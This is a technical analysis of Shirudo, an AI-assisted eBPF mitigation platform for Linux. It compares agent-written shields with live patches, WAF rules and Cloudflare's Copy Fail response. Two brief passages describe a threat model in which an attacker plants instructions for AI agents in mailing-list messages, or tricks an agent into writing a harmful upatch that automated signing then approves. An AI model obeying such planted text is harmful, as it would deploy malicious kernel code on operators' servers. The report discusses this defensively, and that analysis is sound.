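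If an intruder with root can extend the register directly, this refusal would let them block new shields by adding a single event. The machine would accept no new shields until someone resolved the mismatch, but existing shields would stay in place and the operator would know that something was wrong.

The operator can also check a server through remote attestation, in which the server's TPM signs a copy of its measurements and another machine verifies that the signature came from a real TPM (Garrett, 2026, *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*). The operator of the 2,000 servers could use this to find those that never loaded the shield, without trusting what their own software reports.

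Garrett was writing about a system that the game company Epic designed to catch cheaters on Linux. It also combines BPF LSM with secure boot and attestation. Cheaters are harder to defend against in one respect, because they own their machines and control them from the moment they switch them on, while an intruder on a server usually gains access later.

The TPM can prove only that Shirudo reported certain events in a certain order. It doesn't test whether the shield blocks the exploit, and it can't detect unreported events. For example, if an attacker exploits the kernel and disables the shield in memory, the unchanged register still indicates that the shield is loaded.

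### If someone steals the signing key

An attacker with the operator's private key could sign any eBPF program, and that one signature would work on every server that trusts the key. The attacker would still have to get the program onto the servers, either by adding an entry to the tree manifest or by getting root on each machine. The program could then do anything the verifier allows, such as reading other programs' data, killing processes or blocking access to files.

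If the malicious upatch went through Shirudo, the TPM record would list it as an ordinary load. An operator who compared the record with the company's published packages would notice that the upatch was not among them. This would help trace the attack but not prevent it.

Replacing the stolen key is slow because the keyring is sealed to keep out intruders' keys, and nobody, including the operator, can add a key until the next boot. The operator would have to reboot every server, which Shirudo is supposed to make unnecessary.

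The key therefore needs better protection than most of the servers it controls. In the designers' plan, AI agents write upatches and the operator signs them. If a company automated the signing too to save time, the signature would show only that the package came from its pipeline, and an attacker who tricked an agent into writing a harmful upatch would get a valid signature for it.

### Replacing code in a Java program

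Isovalent says a mitigation can block the path an exploit needs, help detect an attack, or replace the vulnerable code with fixed code. Like other eBPF programs, Shirudo's eBPF upatches can't rewrite the body of a kernel function. The code replacement that Shirudo has demonstrated was in Java.

A Java compiler turns source code into bytecode, instructions for a program called the Java virtual machine (JVM). The JVM accepts add-ons called agents, which can change the bytecode of a class, Java's basic unit of code. Linuxiac's *Cisco and OpenAI Unveil Shirudo, an eBPF-Based Linux Security Platform* (2026) reports that Shirudo uses these changes for flaws that eBPF can't handle well. In the launch demonstration, the upatch changed the part of Java that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text.

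This works much like a live patch. The agent can replace the code of an existing method (a function in Java), but normally it can't add a field to a class, so fixes that need new data are difficult here too. A call that is already running finishes with the old code.

Sources differ on when a machine can load a Java upatch. Bisi writes that JVMs load these upatches at startup and must first be configured to do so. OpenAI reports that the demonstration protected a running service without a restart. Both accounts could be true if the service had started with Shirudo's support enabled. Java can also attach an agent to a running program, but since version 21 it has displayed a warning when this happens, and its developers plan to block it by default. It is therefore safer for operators to configure their Java services before they need a shield.

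Shirudo checks the signature of a Java upatch in user space, so the sealed keyring and the check on eBPF loading don't protect it. An intruder with root could restart the service without the upatch or attach another agent. The eBPF verifier doesn't examine the code either. The JVM's own checks prevent most memory errors, but a mistake in the new code can still crash the application or corrupt its data.

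Shirudo has no comparable way to rewrite programs in C, the language of many web servers and databases. For these programs, an eBPF upatch can block an operation that the exploit needs, such as starting a command shell, but it leaves the faulty code unchanged.

### A special kernel and one reboot

In production, Shirudo requires a TPM 2.0 chip and a kernel with Shirudo's own patches. A company therefore has to reboot its servers into that kernel once, which can take weeks in a large fleet, before it can load shields without rebooting. Shirudo is no help to a company that first installs it during an emergency, whereas a WAF rule or a BPF LSM program can work on servers as they are.

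Most modern servers have a TPM. A virtual machine needs a virtual TPM from the cloud provider, so its owner has to trust the provider's version. Linuxiac lists embedded and edge devices among Shirudo's intended uses, but many cheap devices have no TPM.

Some of the kernel changes that Shirudo uses are already in mainline Linux, the official version that Torvalds publishes:

| Kernel change | What it does for Shirudo | Status |
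|---|---|---|
| Basic eBPF signatures | Let the kernel check who signed a program | In mainline |
| Signature check on the loader's data | Covers the shield that the loader installs | Accepted by the eBPF maintainers on July 8, 2026, and now in the official documentation |
| fmod_ret on all system calls | Lets a program refuse any system call | Merged for Linux 7.1 |
| eBPF keyring | Holds the operator's key | Still in testing on August 28, 2026 |
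| Labels on eBPF links, labels on new files, network connections from eBPF | Protect Shirudo's files and let it send reports | Presented as recent additions in October 2026 |
| Attachment and removal by the signed loader | Bring both steps under the signature | Planned |
| Wider use of fmod_ret | Lets programs override more kernel functions | Planned |

The signature fields are in the Linux kernel source, and OpenNET's *Changelog in Linux kernel 7.1* lists the change to fmod_ret. The most important later change is the keyring. Its patches were still under review in late August, according to syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from Google's automated testing system. This was almost certainly too late for Linux 7.3, because maintainers collect new features before work on a release begins. Linux 7.4 was still a release candidate on November 8 (Torvalds, *Linux 7.4-rc2*, 2026). When Shirudo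 came out two weeks later, probably no finished mainline release had everything it needed.

The designers plan to open more kernel functions to fmod_ret at kernel build time, which could make shields much more precise. If `set_label` were one of them, a shield could refuse only the overlong labels, and the operator wouldn't need to keep ordinary users away from the device.

But the function has to be on the list before anyone knows it is faulty, because adding it later requires a new kernel and a reboot. A long list is also risky, because nobody has checked how most of the kernel would behave if the listed functions failed unexpectedly.

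Linuxiac's launch report names no distribution that ships Shirudo or a kernel prepared for it. Distributions with older kernels would also have to backport the changes. For now, a company that wants Shirudo has to build and maintain its own kernel, which large cloud operators already do but most other companies don't.

OpenAI has invited developers, security researchers and operators to help develop Shirudo. It supports x86-64, ARM64 and RISC-V processors. Its BSD 2-Clause license allows companies to use the code in their own products. The eBPF programs are also available under the GPL, the kernel's license, because Linux reserves many helper functions for programs with a GPL-compatible license.

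## How well AI agents write the mitigations

A shield can carry a valid signature, pass the verifier and still miss the attack or break the service it protects. Shirudo's designers want AI agents to write the shields, so the platform's usefulness depends on how well the agents do this. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and try again. The evidence so far comes mainly from a successful demonstration on one Java flaw and an experiment on 489 kernel flaws. In the experiment, the agents could detect most of the attacks but produced few ways to block them.

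### From a bug report to an approved shield

Fastabend and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent takes in data about a flaw, generates test cases and writes an eBPF mitigation. Linuxiac adds that agents can test the mitigation against both exploits and legitimate workloads, while operators control what they deploy. For `set_label`, the invented driver function with the 64-byte buffer, the work might go like this:

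1. The agent reads the disclosure, or the source fix if one exists. It learns that `set_label` never checks a label's length.
2. It writes a reproducer that sends a 200-byte label from an ordinary user's account, then runs it on a test machine to confirm that it corrupts memory.
3. It chooses where to intercept the attack. A program inside `set_label` could read the length but couldn't refuse the call. A program at the security hook for opening files could refuse, but at that point nobody has sent a label yet.
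4. It writes a shield that lets only root open the device file.
5. It runs the reproducer again, which should now fail, and then ordinary programs, which should still work.
6. The operator runs the shield in monitoring mode on real servers. It records every request it would have refused but lets them all through.
7. The operator reviews the code and the results, then signs the shield or sends it back.

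Suppose the monitoring log shows a label-printing service that runs under its own account and opens the device every few minutes. The agent can add an exception for that service, but an intruder who takes over the service could then exploit the flaw. Someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable. An hour of monitoring also won't reveal a program that runs once a month.

If the agent misunderstands the flaw, it may write a reproducer and a shield with the same mistake, and the test will pass even though the shield is wrong. A reproducer from whoever found the flaw is safer.

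The data the agent reads can also be a risk. The designers give the archive of the kernel's mailing lists as an example of a data source, but anyone can post to those lists, including an attacker who hides instructions for AI agents in a message.

### Code instead of policies

An agent could also write Tetragon policies. Isovalent considers this a natural first step but thinks it limits agents. Policy languages hide machine details that people find hard to reason about, but an agent can take in a lot of context and work directly with machine instructions. Thomas Graf, the chief technology officer of Cisco's security business, also considers consoles and policy languages too slow for agents, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*.

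Isovalent is right that policies limit what an agent can do. Galletta found that a single Tetragon policy can't describe an attack made up of several harmless steps, and no Tetragon policy can add a check to a Java method. Graf's point about speed is less convincing, because an agent can write a twenty-line policy in seconds but people will spend far longer deciding whether to trust it.

New code makes that decision harder. A reviewer of the payroll policy in Rice's example has to check one file path, one permitted program and one action. The eBPF programs that enforce the policy are the same for every Tetragon user, so people have had years to find mistakes in them. If an agent writes a new program for the same job, the reviewer has to check its logic as well as its purpose.

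For example, the program might list permitted processes in a map that holds only 1,000 entries, so on a busy server it would refuse the 1,001st legitimate process. The verifier would accept this program, and a short test wouldn't reveal the problem.

Policies are also easier to compare than programs. A company with 50 policies can search them for every rule that affects its database. With 50 programs, someone has to read each one, or ask an agent to do it and trust the answer.

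The designers plan to give agents small pieces of source code called gadgets. These are meant to help agents keep track of context, and reviewers who already know the gadgets would also have less to read. Cisco and OpenAI hope to offer tested shields alongside public vulnerability disclosures, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026). Many companies would then examine the same code, much as they do with Tetragon.

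Operators could also require agents to use a fixed template whenever a simple refusal is enough, and allow new code only for flaws that need it. PET used ready-made templates similarly. This seems better than writing new code for every flaw, because a reviewer's time is scarcer than an agent's.

### The flaw in Java's Base64 decoder

The launch demonstration used Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938), a flaw in how OpenJDK, the most popular software for running Java programs, decodes Base64. Base64 writes every three bytes of data as four characters and uses equals signs to fill an incomplete last group. To decode it faster, OpenJDK includes hand-written machine instructions for processors with a feature called AVX-512 VBMI. These instructions handle misplaced equals signs incorrectly.

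*Java4Shell*, by Calif, the security firm that found the flaw, gives a 65-character trigger: 64 letter As and one equals sign. OpenJDK reserves 50 bytes for the result, and the 64 letters fill 48 of them. At the stray equals sign, the decoder calculates a negative length for the remaining output, so it writes a full 64 bytes, the last 62 of them beyond the reserved memory. Java then rejects the text as invalid, but the decoder may already have overwritten other data.

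Calif used AI to find the flaw in an hour and write a working exploit in two more, for less than $200 in model costs. In its tests, attackers could run their own code on several widely used Java applications without logging in. They had to log in first on others, including Elasticsearch, the search software in Shirudo's demonstration.

Calif rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10, but exploiting it fully takes a lot of work. VulnCheck reproduced the flaw, and *Java4Shell CVE-2026-114938* (Condon, 2026) reports that crashing a vulnerable server was trivial once an attacker could get text to the decoder. To run code, the attacker also has to arrange the server's memory in a particular way and find out where things are in it. Condon did not expect easy or widespread exploitation. Many machines aren't vulnerable, including those with ARM processors or older Intel server chips.

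### The Elasticsearch test

In a controlled test, the Shirudo team asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write a shield for a flaw in Elasticsearch 9.5.5, then attached the shield to a running copy. The shield rejected the team's attempt to exploit the flaw, and Elasticsearch kept running without a restart.

This shield was Java bytecode, not eBPF. It left the faulty machine instructions in the Java virtual machine (JVM) unchanged and added an input check to the Base64 decoder so that malformed text would not reach them. The shield therefore worked like a virtual patch inside the application, and its success is little evidence of how well agents write eBPF shields for the kernel.

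A check for this flaw can be very short. Here is an invented one:

```text
if   the text ends in "="
and  its length is not a multiple of 4
then reject it
```

The trigger has 65 characters, so this check would stop it. But the check would accept 64 letters followed by four equals signs. That input is also invalid, and a tester should try it on the faulty decoder. The check would also reject some valid email attachments, because the version of Base64 used in email allows line breaks, which change the total length. An agent that tested only the published trigger would miss both problems.

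Java4Shell was a favorable case for a shield. Lemire (2026) points out in *Java4Shell* that the text that triggers the flaw isn't valid Base64, so a correct decoder would reject it. A precise check can therefore block the attack without affecting legitimate users. With many kernel flaws, the attacker uses the same operations as everyone else, so the defender has no equally clear way to tell an attack from legitimate use.

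Zorz notes that Shirudo's developers also ran the test and set its conditions. Elasticsearch kept running, but that doesn't prove much on its own. According to Condon, one malicious request usually won't crash a server with default settings, although a burst of them reliably did in VulnCheck's tests. The shield's rejection of the input is better evidence. An outside team could confirm the result by sending the same burst with and without the shield, on a processor that has the flaw.

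### Whether Elasticsearch needed preparation

The team probably configured Elasticsearch for Shirudo before starting it, since Bisi says Java upatches require this, but the published accounts of the test don't confirm it.

The question matters because an operator who has to restart Java anyway has better alternatives. Condon lists two sets of startup options that turn off the faulty instructions, and VulnCheck confirmed that both stop the overflow. One is `-XX:UseAVX=2`. Decoding becomes slower, but no input can trigger the flaw, whereas a shield has to detect every malicious input.

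The operator could also use the restart to install the real fix. Intruder's *CVE-2026-114938* (2026) dates the official patches to November 17, six days before Shirudo's launch. By November 19, the hosting company Upsun had patched some of its Java images and mitigated the flaw in others, according to Upsun's *Java security patches*.

The demonstration is therefore most relevant to the rollout phase, for the many services that their owners have prepared in advance but can't restart for several days. But operators without Shirudo had a simple alternative for Java4Shell, which they wouldn't have for a flaw in the no-fix phase.

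### Whether a WAF rule could have stopped the attack

A WAF rule could probably have stopped the attack on Elasticsearch if the request had passed through the WAF in readable form. Elasticsearch accepts web requests, and the malformed text is easy to describe. VulnCheck's exploit package includes rules for Snort and Suricata, two programs that search network traffic for attacks, so tools outside the application can recognize at least some attacks.

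The rule would work best on a field that always contains Base64, such as the header in which many programs send a username and password. Elsewhere, it could match text that the application never decodes. For example, if a web form has a field with a 64-letter name, the browser may send that name followed by an equals sign, which looks just like an attack. The rule could also miss an attack hidden inside another encoding that the WAF doesn't undo. A check inside the decoder avoids both problems because it receives exactly the text that Java is about to decode.

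A WAF also can't cover every route to the flaw. According to the official description, which Intruder reproduces, attackers can use "multiple protocols", not just web requests. Calif mentions an exploit against Java programs that connect to a malicious server. That attack arrives in the server's reply, which a WAF in front of the victim's own website doesn't inspect.

The WAF's advantage is that one rule can protect many servers, including those whose owners don't know about Shirudo. An operator with both could deploy a WAF rule for the obvious fields immediately while testing a shield for everything else.

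### Detectors for 489 kernel flaws

The designers' other experiment is more informative about eBPF. Fastabend and colleagues had language models write detectors for 489 kernel CVEs, in a scan covering June to September 2026. A detector reports an attempt to exploit a flaw but doesn't stop it. At 33 new kernel CVEs a day, the 489 would be about one in eight of the CVEs from those four months. All of them were high-severity and reproducible. Choosing reproducible flaws favored the agents, because detectors for other flaws are much harder to test.

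A detector succeeded if it loaded, passed a health check and passed the tests with reproducers. The results were as follows:

| Result | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded and passed the tests | 317 | 64.8% |
| A kernel module was missing | 89 | 18.2% |
| The verifier rejected the detector | 34 | 7.0% |
| The function was missing or inlined | 22 | 4.5% |
| The source reference was unknown | 20 | 4.1% |
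| The kernel refused to attach the detector | 7 | 1.4% |

The missing modules probably reflect the test machines more than the agents' ability, because a detector can't attach to a driver that isn't there. Without those 89 cases, the success rate is 317 out of 400, or 79%. But operators can't ignore missing modules, because Linux loads many of them only when a program first needs them. An attacker may be able to make a module load this way, so the detector has to be ready when it does.

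The 34 verifier rejections include only those that remained unresolved, so the agents may have corrected other programs after the verifier rejected them. Agents should be good at this kind of repair, since the verifier reports why it rejected a program and they can retry immediately. Inlined functions are harder to handle, as they are in live patching, because there may be no separate function to attach to.

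The results don't include a false-alarm rate. A detector that raised an alarm at every call to the faulty function would also catch the reproducer, but it would be unusable on a busy server. The number of detectors good enough for daily use may therefore be well below 317.

### Why blocking is harder than detecting

By the time of their talk in October 2026, the designers had 30 verified mitigations, equal to 9.5% of the 317 successful detectors and 6.1% of all 489 CVEs. Fastabend and colleagues describe how many of the 317 they can turn into mitigations as an open question, so these figures don't show that agents fail more than nine times out of ten. Even among the 30, the designers often had to block more than they wanted, with "increasingly more aggressive side effects."

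The difference arises because eBPF programs can read data in places where they can't block an operation. A detector can attach inside `set_label` and read the length, but a shield has to act at a point where eBPF can stop the operation, and here that means blocking short labels too. The designers had the same difficulty with Copy Fail, which they could stop only by preventing a socket from being created, far from the faulty code.

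Mistakes also do more harm when a program blocks activity than when it only detects it. A detector that is wrong once a day wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but a shield with the same error rate may interrupt a customer's payment. A shield therefore needs much more testing before anyone can turn it on.

PET's results suggest that the quality of the agents' code is not the main obstacle. PET used no language model and stopped every flaw its developers could trigger, but it needed a modified kernel that let its programs skip the faulty instruction. On a standard kernel, an agent's program can't skip that instruction, however good the code is.

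Better models may still find narrower ways to block some attacks. For example, an agent could make a shield's decision depend on several steps by the same process, as BPFence does. Letting shields refuse calls to more kernel functions, as the designers plan, would probably help more.

### Other AI-written fixes

Related work from 2025 and 2026 also suggests that writing a plausible fix is now easier than confirming that it is correct. OpenAI's agents wrote a candidate patch for every kernel flaw they found, but few of those flaws had a fix in the main kernel when the study ended. The number fixed depends on the maintainers' workload as well as the quality of the patches, so it doesn't show how many patches were correct.

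Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about language models, but people also write incomplete fixes. A fair test would compare AI-written shields with shields written by engineers under the same time pressure. The designers' results don't include this comparison.

Amazon's RuleForge is closer to Shirudo because it also produces temporary protections. Criticism from a model made its rules more accurate. Shirudo's operators could likewise have a separate agent look for normal requests that a shield would block and attacks that it would miss. This should catch some mistakes that the first agent's tests don't, but two agents that use the same model may overlook the same mistakes.

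### How long approval takes

Several claims about Shirudo's speed cover only a small part of the response. Wheatley reports that agents can deploy signed shields in milliseconds, and two lines in the demonstration's log are 22 milliseconds apart. Neither figure includes the time Codex took to write the shield or the time someone took to test and approve it.

MoveTheNeedle.news points out that the published account of the demonstration gives no timeline from the first information about the flaw to a shield ready for review. It argues that an agent can make drafting much faster, but that the total time saved depends on how quickly people can check and approve the draft.

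The French trade publication LeMagIT was more skeptical. Its article *Shirudo* (2026) describes the platform in the headline as still far from able to stop every attack, and adds in the summary that these temporary patches have not yet been tested in the real world. Cisco and OpenAI do not appear to have replied. The designers had conceded part of the point a month earlier, when they said that deciding whether a mitigation is worth its side effects requires human judgment.

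That judgment could take a lot of time. The 489 CVEs in the experiment work out to about four a day. If a reviewer needed two hours for each shield, checking them all would take about eight hours a day, including weekends. Most companies could skip the flaws in drivers they don't use, and sharing shields would reduce the work further. But each company would still have to test the remaining shields on its own traffic, because its servers may run unusual programs that another company's tests didn't cover.

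## Copy Fail: one kernel flaw and four kinds of stopgap

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) is a Linux kernel flaw that let any local user become root. It is a good case for comparing stopgaps because Linux suppliers dated their fixes and Cloudflare published a timeline of its response.

The flaw is in a feature that lets ordinary programs use the kernel's encryption code. A program opens an AF_ALG socket, specifies an algorithm and sends its data. In 2017, the kernel's developers tried to speed up one module of this feature, `algif_aead`, by having it write its results over its input. With one rarely used algorithm, the kernel could then write four bytes beyond the area meant for the result.

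Those bytes could land in the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory. According to Xint Code, the security team that found the flaw, a user could write four bytes of their choice into the cached copy of any file they could read. By altering the cached copy of a program that runs with root's permissions, they could become root. CIQ, a company that supports Rocky Linux, points out that the file on disk stayed the same, so tools that check files there missed the change.

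Xint Code found the flaw in about an hour of automated scanning. The 732-byte exploit reportedly worked unmodified on every mainstream distribution built since 2017. AlmaLinux (2026), a free distribution compatible with Red Hat's, warned operators of shared servers and of build machines that run other people's code. On such machines, the attacker can already run programs, so the attack doesn't pass through a WAF.

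### From the private report to the last live patch

Most of the early dates below come from Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026), and the later ones from suppliers' notices. Each notice covers particular versions, so a supplier may have fixed other versions earlier or later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 23 | The finder privately reports the flaw to the kernel's developers |
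| April 1 | The source fix enters the mainline kernel |
| April 22 | The flaw gets a public CVE entry, and Red Hat rates it moderate |
| April 29 | Xint Code publishes the flaw and a working exploit; Ubuntu releases an update that disables the faulty module |
| April 30 | Cloudflare turns on its BPF LSM program across its network |
| May 1 | AlmaLinux releases fixed kernels; CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists the flaw as exploited |
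| May 2 | KernelCare offers live patches for most major distributions |
| May 4 | Red Hat releases its first fixed kernel; Oracle has one for Oracle Linux 8 |
| May 6 | Oracle offers a live patch |
| May 9 | SUSE offers live patches |
| May 12 | Red Hat offers live patches |
| May 19 | Ubuntu announces fixed kernels |
| June 1 | Canonical announces live patches for Ubuntu |

The source fix had been public for 28 days when the exploit appeared, but most users couldn't install it. *CVE-2026-31431* (Schaumann, 2026) listed only three fixed kernel releases on April 29: 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. Many servers run older kernels, and nobody had backported the fix to those yet. Fedora, which follows new kernels closely, already had it. For most other users, Copy Fail became public during the packaging phase.

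Writing the fix took little of this time. The developers were reviewing patches two days after the private report. Red Hat learned of the flaw a week before the exploit came out but gave it low priority until April 29, when it made the fix urgent. Packaging can be fast when a team treats a flaw as an emergency. AlmaLinux built fixed kernels on the day of disclosure, asked its community to test them and released them two days later, ahead of Red Hat, though its users still had to reboot.

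### Live patches from different suppliers

The source fix existed on April 1, so live patches could have been ready well before April 29. The earliest date the suppliers' and hosts' notices give for an available live patch is May 2. Yourwebhoster's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), a web host's guide for its customers, reports that KernelCare's patches for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8, AlmaLinux 9, Ubuntu 22.04 and several others were available by that date.

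Distributors were slower to live-patch their own kernels:

| Distribution | Fixed kernel | Distributor's live patch |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle Linux | May 4 | May 6 |
| SUSE | By May 4 | May 9 |
| Red Hat | May 4 | May 12 |
| Ubuntu | May 19 | June 1 |

The gaps in the Oracle and Red Hat rows are approximate because each row compares different kernel versions. LinuxSecurity's *Oracle Linux 8 ELSA-2026-50255 Kernel Important Copy Fail* (2026) covers an older Oracle kernel than the one in Oracle's live-patch notice of May 6.

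The supplier mattered more than the technology. A company that ran Ubuntu 22.04 with KernelCare could live-patch Copy Fail 17 days before *USN-8277-1* (2026) announced Ubuntu's fixed kernels. A company that relied on Canonical's live-patching service had to wait until around June 1, the date of Romer (2026), in *[LSN-0120-1] Linux kernel vulnerability*. By then, an operator who had started rebooting servers on May 19, at a steady rate over 28 days, would have restarted 13/28 of them, or 46%, into a fixed kernel.

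Each live patch took a lot of work, which helps explain the delays. The fix mostly undoes the 2017 change, but the surrounding code had other flaws. CIQ needed ten changes for Rocky Linux, covering three CVEs. Oracle's *New Ksplice updates for RHCK 10 (ELSA-2026-13566)* covers seven CVEs in a single entry for this part of the kernel.

Suppliers also had to build each live patch several times. SUSE's *Security update for the Linux Kernel* (2026) lists packages for three kernel builds, and the package for the newest build fixes six flaws. Red Hat's May 12 notice, *RHSA-2026:15976*, covers five builds.

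A live patch corrects the faulty code and lets every program keep using the encryption sockets, but it doesn't repair the page cache. If an attacker has already altered a cached program, the altered copy can stay in memory until the kernel discards it or the machine reboots.

### Turning the module off

Ubuntu's first protection was much simpler than a live patch. Canonical's security team updated the package that manages kernel modules so that it no longer loaded `algif_aead` (Stanescu, 2026, *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*). The update came out on the day of disclosure, and Ubuntu installs security updates within 24 hours by default.

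Most programs that use the module can do the same encryption in user space, but Stanescu warned that some might not be able to. Programs already using the module might not switch until after a reboot. Canonical planned to reverse the change once fixed kernels were available. Meanwhile, it moved its next round of kernel security updates forward to May 3, according to its *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule*.

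On Red Hat's systems, the code is built into the kernel, so an administrator can't unload it. Red Hat instead gave three boot options. One turns off all AF_ALG sockets, another turns off the faulty module's code, and the third turns off only the affected algorithm. Each requires a reboot, but they were still useful before May 4 because there was no fixed kernel to reboot into yet.

Xint Code recommends using seccomp to block AF_ALG sockets for untrusted programs, even on patched machines. Seccomp is a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program may make. The advice is sensible because few programs need these sockets and the code behind them has had several other flaws.

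### What Cloudflare blocked

Cloudflare installed kernel updates regularly but was still vulnerable, because most of its servers ran Linux 6.12, which had no backport of the fix yet. *How Cloudflare responded to the “Copy Fail” Linux vulnerability*, by Arges, Zaman and Islam, describes what the company did instead.

The engineers first tried to remove the module, as the people who found the flaw had recommended. They tested this in a staging data center, found that other software depended on the module, and undid the change. An internal Cloudflare service uses the kernel's encryption sockets.

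They then wrote a BPF LSM program for the security hook that the kernel calls when a program binds a socket. For an AF_ALG socket, binding is the step at which the program names the algorithm it wants. The rule was roughly this:

```text
if   the socket is not AF_ALG              then allow
if   the program's path is on the list     then allow
otherwise                                  refuse
```

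Before turning the rule on, the engineers used another eBPF program to record which software opened AF_ALG sockets on hundreds of thousands of servers. The internal service was the only legitimate user they found, so they put it on the list. Every other program would get a "permission denied" error. Arges and colleagues report no disruption to customers, and a test on a previously vulnerable machine confirmed that the exploit no longer worked.

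Even with the list in place, an intruder who took over the permitted service could still reach the faulty code. The hook runs only when a program binds a socket, so it also can't stop an attacker who bound one before the rule took effect. The fixed kernel closes both gaps, which are small compared with leaving the sockets open to everyone.

Cloudflare's tools for detecting unusual behavior flagged a test of the exploit within minutes, without a new rule. The security team also looked for earlier attacks. It searched the logs from the 48 hours before disclosure and found no traces of the exploit, and it checked system programs and access records. But the source fix had been public for four weeks, and someone could have worked out the flaw from it at any time, so the log search covered only a small part of that period.

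### Where the hours went

Fastabend and colleagues write that Cloudflare's mitigation took 26 to 30 hours to cover its servers, citing a Cloudflare blog post. Arges and colleagues don't give that figure, but it matches their timeline. Copy Fail became public at 16:00 UTC on April 29, and 26 to 30 hours later is 18:00 to 22:00 on April 30, the evening Cloudflare turned on the rule. Fastabend and colleagues are therefore almost certainly counting from disclosure and including all the preparation.

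According to the post's timeline, staff began to assess the problem around 21:00, five hours after disclosure, although the introduction says they started immediately. They tried to remove the module that evening and drafted the BPF LSM program overnight. Other engineers tested it and prepared it for production the next morning. The survey of AF_ALG sockets took place that afternoon, and enforcement followed in the evening.

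At 17:00, 25 hours after disclosure, Cloudflare was still deciding how to deliver the fixed kernel. The enforcement rollout probably took no more than a few hours. Cloudflare spent most of the time noticing the problem, trying the wrong remedy, writing and testing the program, and finding out what it would break.

The fixed kernel took much longer to deploy. Cloudflare built it once the backport became available and resumed its normal reboots on the morning of May 4. Servers that had restarted earlier that week needed another reboot, which engineers started by hand.

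### How long an average machine waits

Suppose a rollout reaches the same number of machines every hour. The first machine waits almost no time and the last waits for the whole rollout, so the average wait is half the rollout's length:

```text
28-day rollout:    28 days  / 2 = 14 days
28-hour rollout:   28 hours / 2 = 14 hours
```

This assumes that the fix or the rule is ready at the start, that every machine is vulnerable until the rollout reaches it, and that no installation fails. It also treats a machine as safe once it has the rule, even though the permanent fix isn't running yet.

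Cloudflare's rule wasn't ready at the start, so 14 hours is too low. If preparation takes D hours and the rollout R hours, the average wait is:

```text
D + R / 2
```

If the rollout of enforcement began 26 hours after disclosure and finished at 30 hours, the average server waited 26 + 2 = 28 hours. An instant rollout would have reduced this only to 26. Starting the assessment five hours earlier would have shortened the wait more, provided every later step also moved up.

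The same formula gives a rough estimate of the wait without the BPF LSM program. Reboots into the fixed kernel began about 4.7 days after disclosure. If they took the full 28-day cycle, the average server would have waited 4.7 + 14 = 18.7 days, about 16 times as long as with the program. The manual reboots would have shortened this somewhat. Arges and colleagues also mention, without explaining the difference, that Cloudflare deploys kernel updates every two weeks. With a 14-day rollout, the average wait would be 11.7 days, ten times as long as with the program.

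Averages can also hide the risk from the machines that are protected last. An attacker who already has an account on one of them can exploit the flaw there in the meantime.

### A hypothetical Shirudo shield

Shirudo did not exist as a public tool in April 2026, and no published test shows it protecting a company's servers from Copy Fail. The shield described here is hypothetical, for a company that had already installed Shirudo and the modified kernel it needs.

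According to Fastabend and colleagues, blocking the creation of AF_ALG sockets mitigates Copy Fail, whereas eBPF generally can't skip the bad write deeper in the kernel. But when a program creates an AF_ALG socket, it hasn't yet requested an algorithm, so a shield at that point can only refuse all such sockets or make exceptions for particular programs.

The refusal might only slow down a program that can encrypt in user space, but a program without that option would stop working, as Cloudflare's internal service might have. Some laptops use a Wi-Fi program called iwd that depends on AF_ALG sockets, so a blanket refusal could cut off their wireless connection. Many of the designers' 30 verified mitigations had similar side effects.

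A better shield for Copy Fail would act when a program binds the socket, as Cloudflare's did, but check the requested algorithm as well as the program's path. It could then block only the faulty algorithm, which Red Hat's narrowest boot option suggests is enough. The shield wouldn't affect the kernel's own encrypted network connections, because they use the algorithm without going through a socket. Linux lets programs combine algorithms, so a tester would have to check that an attacker couldn't hide the algorithm's name inside a longer one.

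An agent could probably write either version much faster than engineers working overnight. As an invented example, suppose it took one hour to write and test the shield, four to survey existing programs and two for a staged rollout. If work began at disclosure, the average server would wait 6 hours, because it would get the shield halfway through the rollout. If work began five hours later, as in Cloudflare's timeline, the wait would be 11 hours. A quick draft isn't enough, because the survey and any delay in starting also add to the wait. A monitoring upatch that already recorded the use of unusual sockets would remove most of the four-hour survey.

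Shirudo could have helped most in the weeks before disclosure. Its design is meant to have agents read the kernel's mailing list archives. An agent that recognized the April 1 fix as a serious security fix could have prepared a shield four weeks before the exploit came out. Nobody has shown that an agent would have picked that fix out of thousands of other changes, and attackers could run the same search.

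Cloudflare already had engineers who could write such a program and a system for deploying it, so Shirudo would have changed less there than at a company without kernel specialists. But without specialists, that company would also find it harder to judge whether the agent's shield was safe.

### Dirty Frag and the missing fix

In May 2026, another local privilege escalation, Dirty Frag, became public before distributions had fixes ready. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had discovered two kernel flaws that together let an ordinary user become root on most major distributions. Kim reported them to the distributors' private mailing list with a five-day embargo, but someone else published an exploit the same day, according to It's FOSS's *Dirty Frag is a New Linux Exploit That Grants Root*. Machines with the Copy Fail fix were still vulnerable to Dirty Frag.

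Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* describes major distributions hurrying to release fixes. The distributions couldn't build live patches until they had a reliable source fix. A WAF didn't help against these vulnerabilities, just as it hadn't helped against Copy Fail.

An operator could still turn off the affected kernel features or block an operation that the exploit needed. Anyone who could write a BPF LSM program could do the second, and an agent could have written the same block as a Shirudo shield if the platform had existed. The leaked exploit would have served as a reproducer. But the defender first had to find an operation that the attack required, and then find out which other programs used it. Cloudflare's list of programs that open AF_ALG sockets wouldn't help with that for a flaw in a different part of the kernel.

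A third flaw, Fragnesia, followed within days. In *Re*, a mailing-list reply of May 13, Kim wrote that a May 5 security patch had accidentally made the flaw exploitable. Any live patch that copied that change would have had the same effect. In June, SUSE (2026) was still shipping live patches with the "final dirty.frag related fixes".

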